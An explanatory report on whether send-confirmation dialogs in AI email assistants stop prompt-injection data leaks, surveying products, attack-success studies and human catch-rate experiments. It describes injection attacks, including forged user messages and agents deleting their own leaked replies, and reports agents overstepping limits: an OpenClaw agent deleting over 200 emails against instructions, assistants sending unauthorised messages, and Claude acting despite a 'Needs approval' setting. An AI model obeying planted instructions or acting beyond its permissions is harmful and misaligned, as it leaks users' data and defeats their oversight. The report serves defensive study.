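# Send confirmations in AI assistants: do users catch messages that leak their data?

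## What is a send confirmation, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI assistant, or agent, is a language model connected to tools. A language model alone only produces text, but with tools it can search a mailbox, open an attachment, add a meeting to a calendar or send an email. It does these things by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out. A tool call for an email specifies the action ("send email"), the recipients, the subject, the body and any attachments. The email is sent only when the software runs that request.

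A send confirmation is a dialog that shows the user a pending message and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Some products use an enforced confirmation, which the software around the model imposes and the model cannot skip. Others use a model-requested confirmation, which appears only if the model triggers it and is therefore weaker when the model itself has gone wrong.

Attackers get an assistant to act for them mainly through prompt injection. They plant instructions in content the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing, except that the attacker fools the model instead of the person. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, one of the messages contains an attack, and the agent looks up the user's bank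 statements and shares them with the attacker. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it.

An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every assistant that obeys it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers had not yet adopted the technique to any significant degree. Eleven months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. This is evidence that attackers are trying the technique, but not of how many attempts succeed.

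### A reply to a supplier

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small furniture company tells her assistant to reply to the timber supplier and confirm the delivery date. To find the date, the assistant searches her mailbox for the supplier's name and reads the results. One is an email from last week that looks like a routine note from the supplier's accounts department, but an attacker sent it from an address one letter different from the real one. In a few lines meant for the assistant, the attacker claims, in ordinary office language, that replies about this order should include the other timber quotes her company has received, with a copy to accounts.

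The manager skimmed that email or never opened it, but the assistant reads all of it. If the attack works, the assistant finds two rival suppliers' quotes in another thread and prepares a tool call to send an email. The email is addressed to the real supplier, with the attacker copied. It opens with the delivery date, as requested, followed by a short paragraph of competitors' prices. Then a dialog appears with the draft, two buttons and the question "Send?".

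Nothing looks odd to the manager. She asked for a reply to the supplier, and the draft is polite and has the right date. The leak consists of one paragraph and one address in that draft. If she presses Send, she approves the leak and completes the attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides attacks like this into a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the planted email is the source and the send tool is the sink. Guarding the source is hard because a well-made attack reads like normal correspondence. OpenAI gives an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that poses as a follow-up on restructuring materials and tells the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. In testing, it worked half the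 time when the user asked for research on the day's emails about hiring. OpenAI concludes that a filter on incoming text will miss such attacks, so designers should also limit the damage a fooled assistant can do. A send confirmation is one such limit. In principle, it can stop the leak however the attacker fooled the assistant, as long as the user refuses to send the message.

### What the user has to do

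For the dialog to stop the leak, the manager has to do several things, none of them automatic:

1. **See it.** The dialog has to appear before the message goes out, and she has to be there when it does.
2. **Read it.** That means the whole draft, including the copy field and the paragraph below the part she asked for.
3. **Know what should be in the message.** She has to remember that she asked for a delivery date and nothing else, and realise that the prices are not the supplier's business.
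4. **Recognise the recipient.** The name "Accounts" is no help. She has to look at the address and notice the wrong letter.
5. **Refuse.** She has to press Cancel, although the supplier is waiting and she will now have to fix the reply or write it herself.

Knowing the content and recognising the recipient can partly substitute for each other, since either the prices or the strange address would be reason enough to cancel. Nothing can replace the rest, because a manager who notices the prices but presses Send anyway still leaks them.

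OpenAI advises users to check that the action looks right and that the information is appropriate to share in that context. This is sensible advice, and it asks for a lot. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum developed, to spell out what "appropriate" depends on. They apply it to an assistant's actions through five questions:

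- Who originated the request?
- Who will receive the result?
- Whose data or interests are at stake?
- What kind of information or action is involved?
- Under what authority does it happen?

In the supplier case, the answers are an attacker, a look-alike address, two rival timber firms, confidential prices, and an instruction from the manager that covered only a date. A plain dialog with address fields and a body gives her direct evidence about the recipient and the kind of information. It doesn't show that the idea of including the quotes came from last week's email. She has to work that out herself by noticing that she didn't ask for them.

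### Mistakes, attacks and records

People want three different things from a confirmation, and it is easy to credit it with one because it delivers another.

The most ordinary purpose of a send confirmation is to catch honest mistakes, where the assistant misjudges what its user wanted and no attacker is involved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested for such mistakes with 100 simulated email threads. In each, a colleague asks for both an internal task that the user has authorised, such as updating a tracker, and a message to an outside contact that the user has not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

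Newer models still sometimes leak data or send unauthorised messages in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Without instructions about when to ask the user, GPT-6 Astra exfiltrated data at a rate of 4.3% and sent unauthorised external messages at a rate of 1.7%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, were 14.1% and 12.9%. OpenAI built these tasks to provoke errors, so the results don't predict how often errors happen in ordinary use. They do show that there are errors for a confirmation to catch even when no attacker is involved.

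Attacks are harder for a reviewer to catch than an assistant's own mistakes, because the attacker has tried to make the draft look right. Users can often spot a mistake, such as the wrong Peter or an attachment from another project. An attacker can choose a plausible address and put the private data in a message the user is expecting. Attackers can also hide the traces. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest they ran, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant performed the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with at least some successes against every model.

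No human approver took part in that contest, so its results don't show whether a dialog would have helped. It might have, because Dziemian and colleagues observe that users tend to see only the assistant's final response, and that the logs of its actions are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A confirmation appears before the action and shows the user the message itself. This helps less if the hijacked model also writes the description in the dialog.

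The remaining job of a send confirmation is to record who was responsible. When a user clicks Send, the system can log who approved the message and when, which a company may want for an audit or a dispute. This record serves its purpose even if nobody read the message. In the supplier example, the log would name the manager as the person who approved sending two competitors' prices to a stranger.

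So evidence about one job doesn't transfer to the others. A company whose staff correct a lot of bad drafts has learned something about catching mistakes but very little about stopping attacks, and it can't learn about either from a complete set of approval records. Researchers have to measure directly how often people refuse a harmful action when a dialog gives them the chance.

### Why ask a person at this point

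An email is easy to fix as a draft but hard to undo once sent. Until the tool call runs, the rival quotes are still inside the company. Afterwards a copy sits on a server the company doesn't control, and the "undo send" button in common mail programs only works by holding a message back for a few seconds. The security firm Gray Swan builds its test of prompt injection around what Anthropic describes as irreversible harmful actions, including private data exfiltration, data destruction and unintended payments. If designers are going to interrupt the user at all, just before sending is a reasonable time to do it.

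If models ignored planted instructions, users would not need to check messages for leaks caused by them. The best models now mostly do ignore them. Gray Swan tests this by replaying 1,804 attacks from its public contests across 37 scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer in that comparison, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

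Even a small success rate matters because sending email is free. If the 0.1% figure carried over to real inboxes, an attacker who wrote to a thousand of them would expect about one success. That is a big assumption, though, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

The real risk may be lower, partly because Claude Fable 5.1 failed mostly in scenarios where it operates a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to an assistant with a send-email tool, the attack success rate was 0.0% even after fifteen attempts. An experiment outside the labs was also encouraging. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes putting an assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw on a public email address and inviting strangers to extract a secret file from it. The assistant received more than 6,000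 emails and leaked nothing. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than those in the September tests.

This is a good result for the model, but the set-up was easier to defend than a working mailbox. The assistant was instructed never to reveal the file and not to reply to emails at all, so an attacker first had to persuade it to reply. After about 500 messages, it noted in its memory that the volume looked like a coordinated security exercise. The purchasing manager's assistant has no such warning, and its job is to reply to people.

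Attacks tailored to the target give reason to expect more trouble. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write attack emails against an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after seeing the outcome, for up to fifteen rounds in each of three parallel runs. The assistant's user had asked only for tasks like summarising, so an attack counted as successful if the assistant called its send tool. Unrevised emails worked in 0.67% of cases. The revising attacker succeeded in 96.7%, and its first email was enough 61.4% of the time. The same emails, unchanged, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The attacker could see the assistant's system prompt (its standing instructions), the models predate the September ones, and the test measured unauthorised sending, whether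 or not the message contained secrets. Even so, the gap between 0.67% and 96.7% is a reason not to rely too heavily on any score from a fixed list of attacks.

The trick that worked most often in that experiment also explains why the assistant should ask the user rather than another checker. The attacker forged an earlier message from the user inside the email thread, and the assistant took it for real permission. Suppose last week's email to the furniture company had quoted the manager as saying "fine to share the other quotes". Either she or the attacker could have written that. If the assistant sees identical text in both cases and can't check who wrote it, it must send with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* if the quote is forged, and blocks a genuine request with probability 1 − *p* if the quote is real, so reducing one error increases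 the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formally prove this trade-off. They don't claim that such indistinguishable cases always exist, since that depends on what the assistant can verify. The solutions they name include consulting the user and requiring cryptographic proof of who sent a message.

The best argument for showing the manager the draft is that she knows whether she agreed to share those quotes. But showing it to her only helps if she thinks about this before she clicks Send.

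## When do assistants ask before sending?

The purchasing manager can read a draft before it goes out only if the assistant shows it to her. At the end of 2026, whether it does depends on the product, the plan her company pays for and the mode her session is running in. This also changes quickly, so a Claude user who was asked to confirm every email in August may not be asked to confirm any in November.

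### What the products do now

ChatGPT can send email through connected accounts such as Gmail and Outlook. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* (1 September 2026 version) lists four permission levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs approval even to read. Under "Allow read actions", it reads freely but asks before changing anything. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it can take actions that OpenAI's system rates as low risk without asking, while riskier actions may trigger a prompt or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the prompts, and OpenAI labels it an elevated risk.

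OpenAI gives sending an email, message or invitation as an example of an action that may need extra review. So the assistant should usually ask before sending even at the third level, though OpenAI's wording doesn't guarantee it. Some people with personal accounts also see an "Always allow" button on the prompt, which stops the assistant from asking about later actions. OpenAI doesn't offer that button to members of company workspaces, or for actions it thinks need additional safety review.

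In TechRadar's hands-on test, *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the prompt was a small card that described the planned action and offered two choices, Allow and Deny. The tester had to click "Details" to read the exact email, so a user in a hurry can click Allow without seeing it.

Whether Claude asks before sending an email depends on its mode. Outside Auto mode, it asks by default before it sends, answers or forwards each email, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* (version of 27 November 2026). In Auto mode, a separate automated reviewer allows or blocks the action in place of the user. The email then goes out without a question unless the reviewer flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the reviewer can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve their own emails can choose Manual mode,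 or set the tool to "Always ask" where that option exists.

Calendar invitations follow the same rule, but the rules for chat messages vary. When a task in a shared channel uses someone's own connected accounts, Anthropic has Claude ask that person for permission once, at the start. If they press "Allow", Claude works in Auto mode and checks back before posting anything that looks sensitive. Claude can't post in Microsoft Teams through the Microsoft 365 connection described in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). That connection has been able to send email since July, if an administrator enables it, but it can only read Teams.

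Work, an assistant from the French company Mistral, still asks the user before it sends an email, posts in Slack or creates a calendar event, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. A user can click "Always allow" to approve a function in advance, but the approval lasts only for the current session.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent software from the public hacking test described above, commonly reaches Gmail through gog, a command-line program that it runs like any other command. It has no single email-sending function where a confirmation could be added. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in the version of 25 November 2026, describes a system for making such commands wait for a person's approval. The system is off by default when commands run directly on the owner's machine.

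| Product | Before an email goes out | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected apps (September 2026) | Depends on the permission level; a prompt or a refusal is likely for a send | "Always allow" or "Allow all actions", on some accounts |
| Claude with Gmail, outside Auto mode (November 2026) | A prompt for each send, reply or forward | Auto mode, or a company setting that lets members drop the prompt |
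| Claude with Gmail, Auto mode (November 2026) | No prompt unless the automated reviewer flags the email or the organisation requires approval | Manual mode or "Always ask" |
| Mistral Work (undated) | A prompt | "Always allow", for one session |
| OpenClaw with gog (November 2026) | No enforced prompt by default; the model has an instruction to confirm | The owner turns on command approvals |

### Who does the asking

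The last row of the table describes a different kind of protection from the others, and the difference comes from where the question originates.

Many assistants now make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the application gets a list of tools from a service, the model picks one, and the application passes the request on. An enforced confirmation uses ordinary code to hold the request before it reaches the service. The code recognises a send, shows the dialog and forwards the request only after the user clicks to confirm. A hijacked model can put anything in the request, but it can't make the code skip the confirmation.

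The protocol's designers recommend asking the user before a tool runs, but they don't require it. Under the June 2025 specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications should show confirmation prompts. In technical standards, "should" marks strong advice that developers may choose not to follow. An assistant can therefore follow the protocol and still send email without asking anyone.

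A model-requested confirmation relies on an instruction in the text the model reads, and doesn't itself hold the command until the user approves it. Playbooks' *gog* reproduces the instruction file that teaches OpenClaw's model to use gog. The file contains examples of the send command, followed by a list of notes that includes the line "Confirm before sending mail or creating events." If the owner has left command approvals off, that line is the only safeguard. A model that follows it asks in the chat first, but if the model runs the command without asking, the email is sent.

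Confirmation can fail silently when it depends on the model choosing to ask. If the model doesn't ask, the email can go out without any prompt appearing, whereas a broken enforced dialog usually leaves the email unsent and someone complains. Suppose a purchasing manager's assistant has asked her before every reply for a month. She has good reason to think it is required to ask, and if it skips the question one day, nothing on the screen alerts her.

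An attacker can also directly target the instruction to ask before sending. The most successful trick in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment was a forged message from the user. Such a message can defeat the instruction, because a model told to get permission will stop asking once it treats the forged message as permission. An enforced dialog would still appear in that case.

### The deleted inbox

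The best-known failure of this kind involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 messages.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue gave the agent her real inbox after it had earned her trust by working well on a smaller "toy" inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot, in which the agent runs a series of gog commands and announces a plan to trash everything older than a certain date that isn't on its keep list, while Yue types messages asking what it is doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run, "like I was defusing a bomb",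 to the computer it was running on.

Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her real inbox was much bigger than the test one, and she believes its volume triggered this. If the summary left out the instruction to wait, the model would have continued without it. The exact cause is uncertain because the public record consists mostly of her own posts and screenshots. But the mechanism is plausible, since even with a good model, the software can cut a safety rule that is kept in the same text as everything else.

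The weeks on the toy inbox showed that the model retained her rule there, but not that anything enforced it. Yan opens with the same incident and draws the same distinction between a plain-language instruction and an authorisation boundary.

The agent in this case deleted mail rather than sending it, and no data leaked. But it used gog, which can also send mail, and it ran its commands without waiting for approval. In OpenClaw's current software, an owner can set approvals to "always", which makes each ordinary command wait for a person, no matter how much of the conversation is missing from the model's context.

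### How reliably do models ask?

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the two tests of unauthorised sending described earlier, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email threads and OpenAI's simulated office work. In both, newer models sent messages without authorisation much less often than older ones. In the email threads, a plain instruction to get sign-off stopped two of the three models from doing so completely.

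Neither test included an attacker, though, and finding no failures in 100 threads can't rule out a failure rate of one or two per cent, which would matter to somebody whose assistant sends thirty emails a day. The tests also didn't cover the situation Yue described, a very long session in which the instruction itself may have dropped out of the assistant's context.

In its guide to prompt injection, OpenAI says only that it "often" designs agents to ask for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email. It also advises against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review all your email and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model, even one designed to check first.

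A permission setting that looks enforced can also involve a model. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested each permission setting in five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using fresh accounts. They set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it for a draft. Claude created the draft without asking for approval. The browser's log showed that the request was tagged as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

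A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but the log is better, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They concluded that a language model was sometimes deciding whether approval was needed, even though the setting was labelled "Needs approval". This is an inference, because they couldn't inspect Anthropic's code. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They caught an unapproved draft, which stays in the user's own mailbox, not an unapproved send, but a user who had chosen that setting would still have been wrong about what it did.

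Researchers found that in ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, the model operates a web browser on a remote computer. The researchers found no permission settings there, and ChatGPT freely did things that needed permission elsewhere, such as opening Gmail. An enforced dialog on the Gmail connection protects only that connection. If the same assistant can log in to the Gmail website and press Send there, the user must rely on the model to ask first.

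### Two surveys of permission systems

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems had runtime approval, in which the user approves or rejects individual operations as they come up. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services the agent may reach, and 14 let them write rules.

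Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and counted a system toward the 71% if it shipped at least one mechanism of the kind. They didn't count how many systems have it on by default, or for which actions, so the figure isn't the share of assistants that ask before sending an email. The examples they name are mostly coding tools, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, where the user is usually asked to approve a command or a file change. The count does show that makers knew how to build these dialogs and mostly chose to.

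Wang and colleagues also point out that many of the written rules users rely on are only text given to the model, which they consider no better than a promise from the agent to behave. This is the same problem as with gog, but in products from much larger companies.

Michael and Roesner survey 21 systems proposed in research that let individual users set permissions. Only three enforce a policy by having the user decide when an action comes up, and two of those turn each answer into a rule for later requests. Most of the others try to avoid asking the user. Twelve systems aim to require little effort, for example by predicting what the user would want or accepting rules in everyday language. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which fixed code or the user, rather than a model, decides whether to allow an action, and 11 state their policies in a formal notation. No system combines low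 effort, deterministic enforcement and formal policies.

Researchers saw two extremes in the commercial products. Either the user answers a great many prompts, or a model decides and the user learns little about how. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest of the five, with no way to approve actions in advance. By September, OpenAI's help page listed "Always allow" and "Allow all actions". OpenAI may have loosened the rules over the summer, or those options may appear only on some accounts, since they depend on the account, the app and the workspace.

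### The move to automated review

Wang and colleagues treated the spread of approval dialogs as evidence in itself. Companies had independently chosen to keep a person involved, and no deployed system, they wrote, relied on "an LLM alone" to judge whether an action was safe. But the dialogs may simply have spread because they are easy to build. Within six months, the argument from their spread had become harder to make.

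On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, would default to Auto mode on individual and Team plans, replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The reviewer lets safe actions go ahead; if it blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another approach. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic extended this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before making Auto mode the default for their organisations.

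The notice covers actions in general, so it has to be read with the Gmail help page to see what applies to email. In August, 9to5Google reported that Claude could now send from Gmail and quoted Anthropic's rule at the time, which was that Claude asks before each send by default. The November version adds "outside Auto mode" to that sentence. Most new sessions on those plans now start in Auto mode, so the exception applies to more people than the rule does.

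On a Team plan with default settings, the furniture company's reply to the timber supplier can go out without a confirmation dialog. The manager would then have no chance to read the copy field, and the reviewer would have to work out that the competitors' quotes don't belong in the message or that the accounts address is wrong.

Anthropic made the change because people approve almost everything and its reviewer caught many more of the dangerous commands than they did. Those tests come from Claude Code, and Anthropic says the data apply specifically to it, which limits what we can conclude about email. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone who knows commands, but whether a paragraph of timber prices is a leak depends on what the manager agreed to share. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen Auto mode in all its products, so some of the benefit may carry over to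 email.

Anthropic's advice to users has been more cautious than its default setting. As of 30 August, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed Auto mode as the default in one version of the browser assistant. In the same guide, Anthropic told users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider going back to manual approval, when the work has real consequences, such as work involving money, important files or "messages sent as you".

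Other makers have moved less far toward automated review. OpenAI has an automated reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, but Michael and Roesner found it off by default in the spring. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" level lets OpenAI's system make some decisions, but riskier actions still lead to a prompt or a refusal. OpenClaw announced an automated reviewer in *Safer Than YOLO* that owners can turn on. It can approve a single low-risk command and passes anything doubtful to a person. This adds a check, because OpenClaw's default is still to run commands without a prompt.

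When people set the rules themselves, they mostly want the assistant to ask first. Yan had participants without a software background set standing rules for an agent in four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members may let such actions run without asking.

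## How often do people refuse a harmful action when asked?

Most of Yan's participants wanted the agent to ask them first. How much asking protects them depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse when shown them. The catch rate has to be read alongside the rate of false refusals, which is how often people refuse actions they wanted, because someone who refuses everything catches every attack but gets no work done.

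Three experiments from 2026 come closest to measuring how often people refuse an AI agent's harmful action when asked to approve it. They cover coding commands, hijacked assistants in nine kinds of work, and a day of personal errands. None of them tested the purchasing manager's situation, where the user sees a draft containing competitors' prices and must decide whether to click Send.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

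Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing Auto mode as the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own projects were at risk. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

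Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points.

Testers also refused less often as sessions got longer, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start, which would explain part of the drop. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue isn't the whole problem.

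The 143 refusals are harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no false-refusal rate for the testers. Some testers recognised the danger, but others may refuse requests now and then regardless. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers had similar habits, the 13.6% refusal rate means that some of them noticed the danger, but the 5% rate late in a session is not far above the ordinary 3%.

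The company also ran its automated reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Testers therefore caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, or about 5%. On these figures, adding a human check after the automated reviewer would raise the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

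Anthropic commissioned the study, which compared the testers with Claude Code, a product it sells, and published these numbers to justify switching the prompts off. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constant approvals, but he points out that the reviewer missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In an earlier, less favorable benchmark by Anthropic, the reviewer missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped and wrongly flagged 0.4% of real traffic, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*.

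The testers may also have refused less often than they would at work, because they had nothing to lose by approving a command that wiped a throwaway environment. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers". The results depend a good deal on how many of them could understand a dangerous command.

### What people notice when an attack succeeds

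*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to agents that an attacker has already compromised. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a paid-study site, and gave each of them three of nine tasks. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a CV pushed the agent to favour a candidate. In another, a ride-booking tool's description included an instruction to add ten dollars to a competitor's price. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model on which the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time in the researchers' checks, so almost every participant had something to notice.

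One of the nine tasks is close to the supplier case. The participant asks an agent to review and answer email, and one of the messages comes from an attacker, who tells the agent to collect personal information from the other emails, send it back in a reply, and then delete both the request and the reply. The agent does all of this without showing a draft or waiting for anyone to press Send.

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning. Some participants saw a single notice at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder next to each of the agent's answers. The rest got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious, which they had to acknowledge before continuing. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

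By that generous measure, people noticed 8.6% of the attacks with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly described the attack less often, in 2.7% of cases with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. The cover letter attack made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University", which is easy to see once something prompts people to look. Finding out that an agent has sent a reply to the wrong person takes more investigation, especially if the agent has deleted the reply.

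However, the email figures are based on very few people, and the number has to be calculated. Li and colleagues give two sets of group sizes, each adding up to 303 people. The groups have 101, 103 and 99 people in the text, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results tables. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% matches the tables, whereas the group sizes in the text would produce about 17.8%. The percentages also seem to count tasks, not people. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%, but 47 tasks out of 549 (three for each person) does.

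The headline result that "only 8.6% of participants" perceived the attacks is better understood as 8.6% of attacks being noticed. The researchers counted 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so someone who met three attacks had a better chance of spotting at least one than the headline figure suggests.

If the 60 people who got the alert were spread evenly over the tasks, about 20 of them did the email task. Fifteen per cent of 20 is three people, and at the lower rate of 9.3% we would expect about two. A difference of one person is too small to show whether alerts help with email.

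Someone who notices a leak may also still approve it, so noticing doesn't always lead to refusal. However, a confirmation dialog would have given these participants a better chance of catching the leak, because it would have shown them the reply before the agent could send and delete it. The study is good evidence that people don't detect leaks by watching an assistant work, but it doesn't show how often they would catch one in a send confirmation.

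### Seven things nobody asked for

Yan's experiment was milder, with no attacker and no real consequences. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of sorting the inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, eleven were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

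Thirty-four participants approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false-refusal rate of about 6%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on decisions over the whole day, or about eight seconds per decision.

For another 44 participants, a model screened the actions first. It let eight go ahead and passed ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Yan had generated these decisions beforehand and used the same ones for everyone, so an unrequested action went through in this group only if the participant approved it. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

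The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began. They blocked the least, 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), even though they had just thought about what they wanted from an assistant. Most of their rules were "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. They were prompted about 199 of the 245 actions and approved 133 of those. "Never" rules blocked 31 actions outright, and "allow" rules let 15 run without a prompt.

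| Unrequested action | Approved, when people decided every action | Approved, with a model screening first | Approved, when an "ask" rule led to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| Read the user's private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | 37 of 44 (84.1%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
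| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The last column makes the rule-writers look more careless than they were. Anyone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private data could choose "never" and avoid the prompt, which left more relaxed people to answer it. For private messages, the rate can be recalculated to include all 35 rule-writers. Of these, 10 chose "never" for private data, 2 chose "allow", and 17 of the other 23 approved when asked. The assistant therefore got to read the messages of 19 of the 35 people, or 54%. That is still higher than the 35% among those who decided every action, but by much less than in the last column.

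Yan can't say why writing rules went with more approvals. People may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test that. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the original random assignment. The standing-rules group's shortfall against per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its shortfall against the screening model did not.

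The row on posting publicly is the most relevant to leaks, because it's the only one of the seven where the action publishes something about the user. Nearly four in five people who decided every action refused it. That is the best result for a human reviewer in any of these experiments, and the prompt stated in everyday words what was about to become public. More than a third of the same people agreed to let the assistant read private messages, which isn't itself a leak to an outsider but has to happen before the assistant can leak what the messages contain.

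Not every approval was a mistake. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport, and it's hard to see the harm in that. Leaving that action out raises the catch rate for per-action approval from 59.6% to 67.6%. Some people presumably also wanted the $12 travel insurance. But other approvals are harder to explain as preferences. Before the task, Yan had asked participants how they wanted an assistant to handle various actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later prompts were for actions the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

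### Why the results are so far apart

| Experiment | How common the bad cases were | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One request in a session | Refusing the command | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues, one-time notice | Every task | Reporting something odd afterwards | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues, interrupting alert | Every task | Reporting something odd afterwards | 25.0% |
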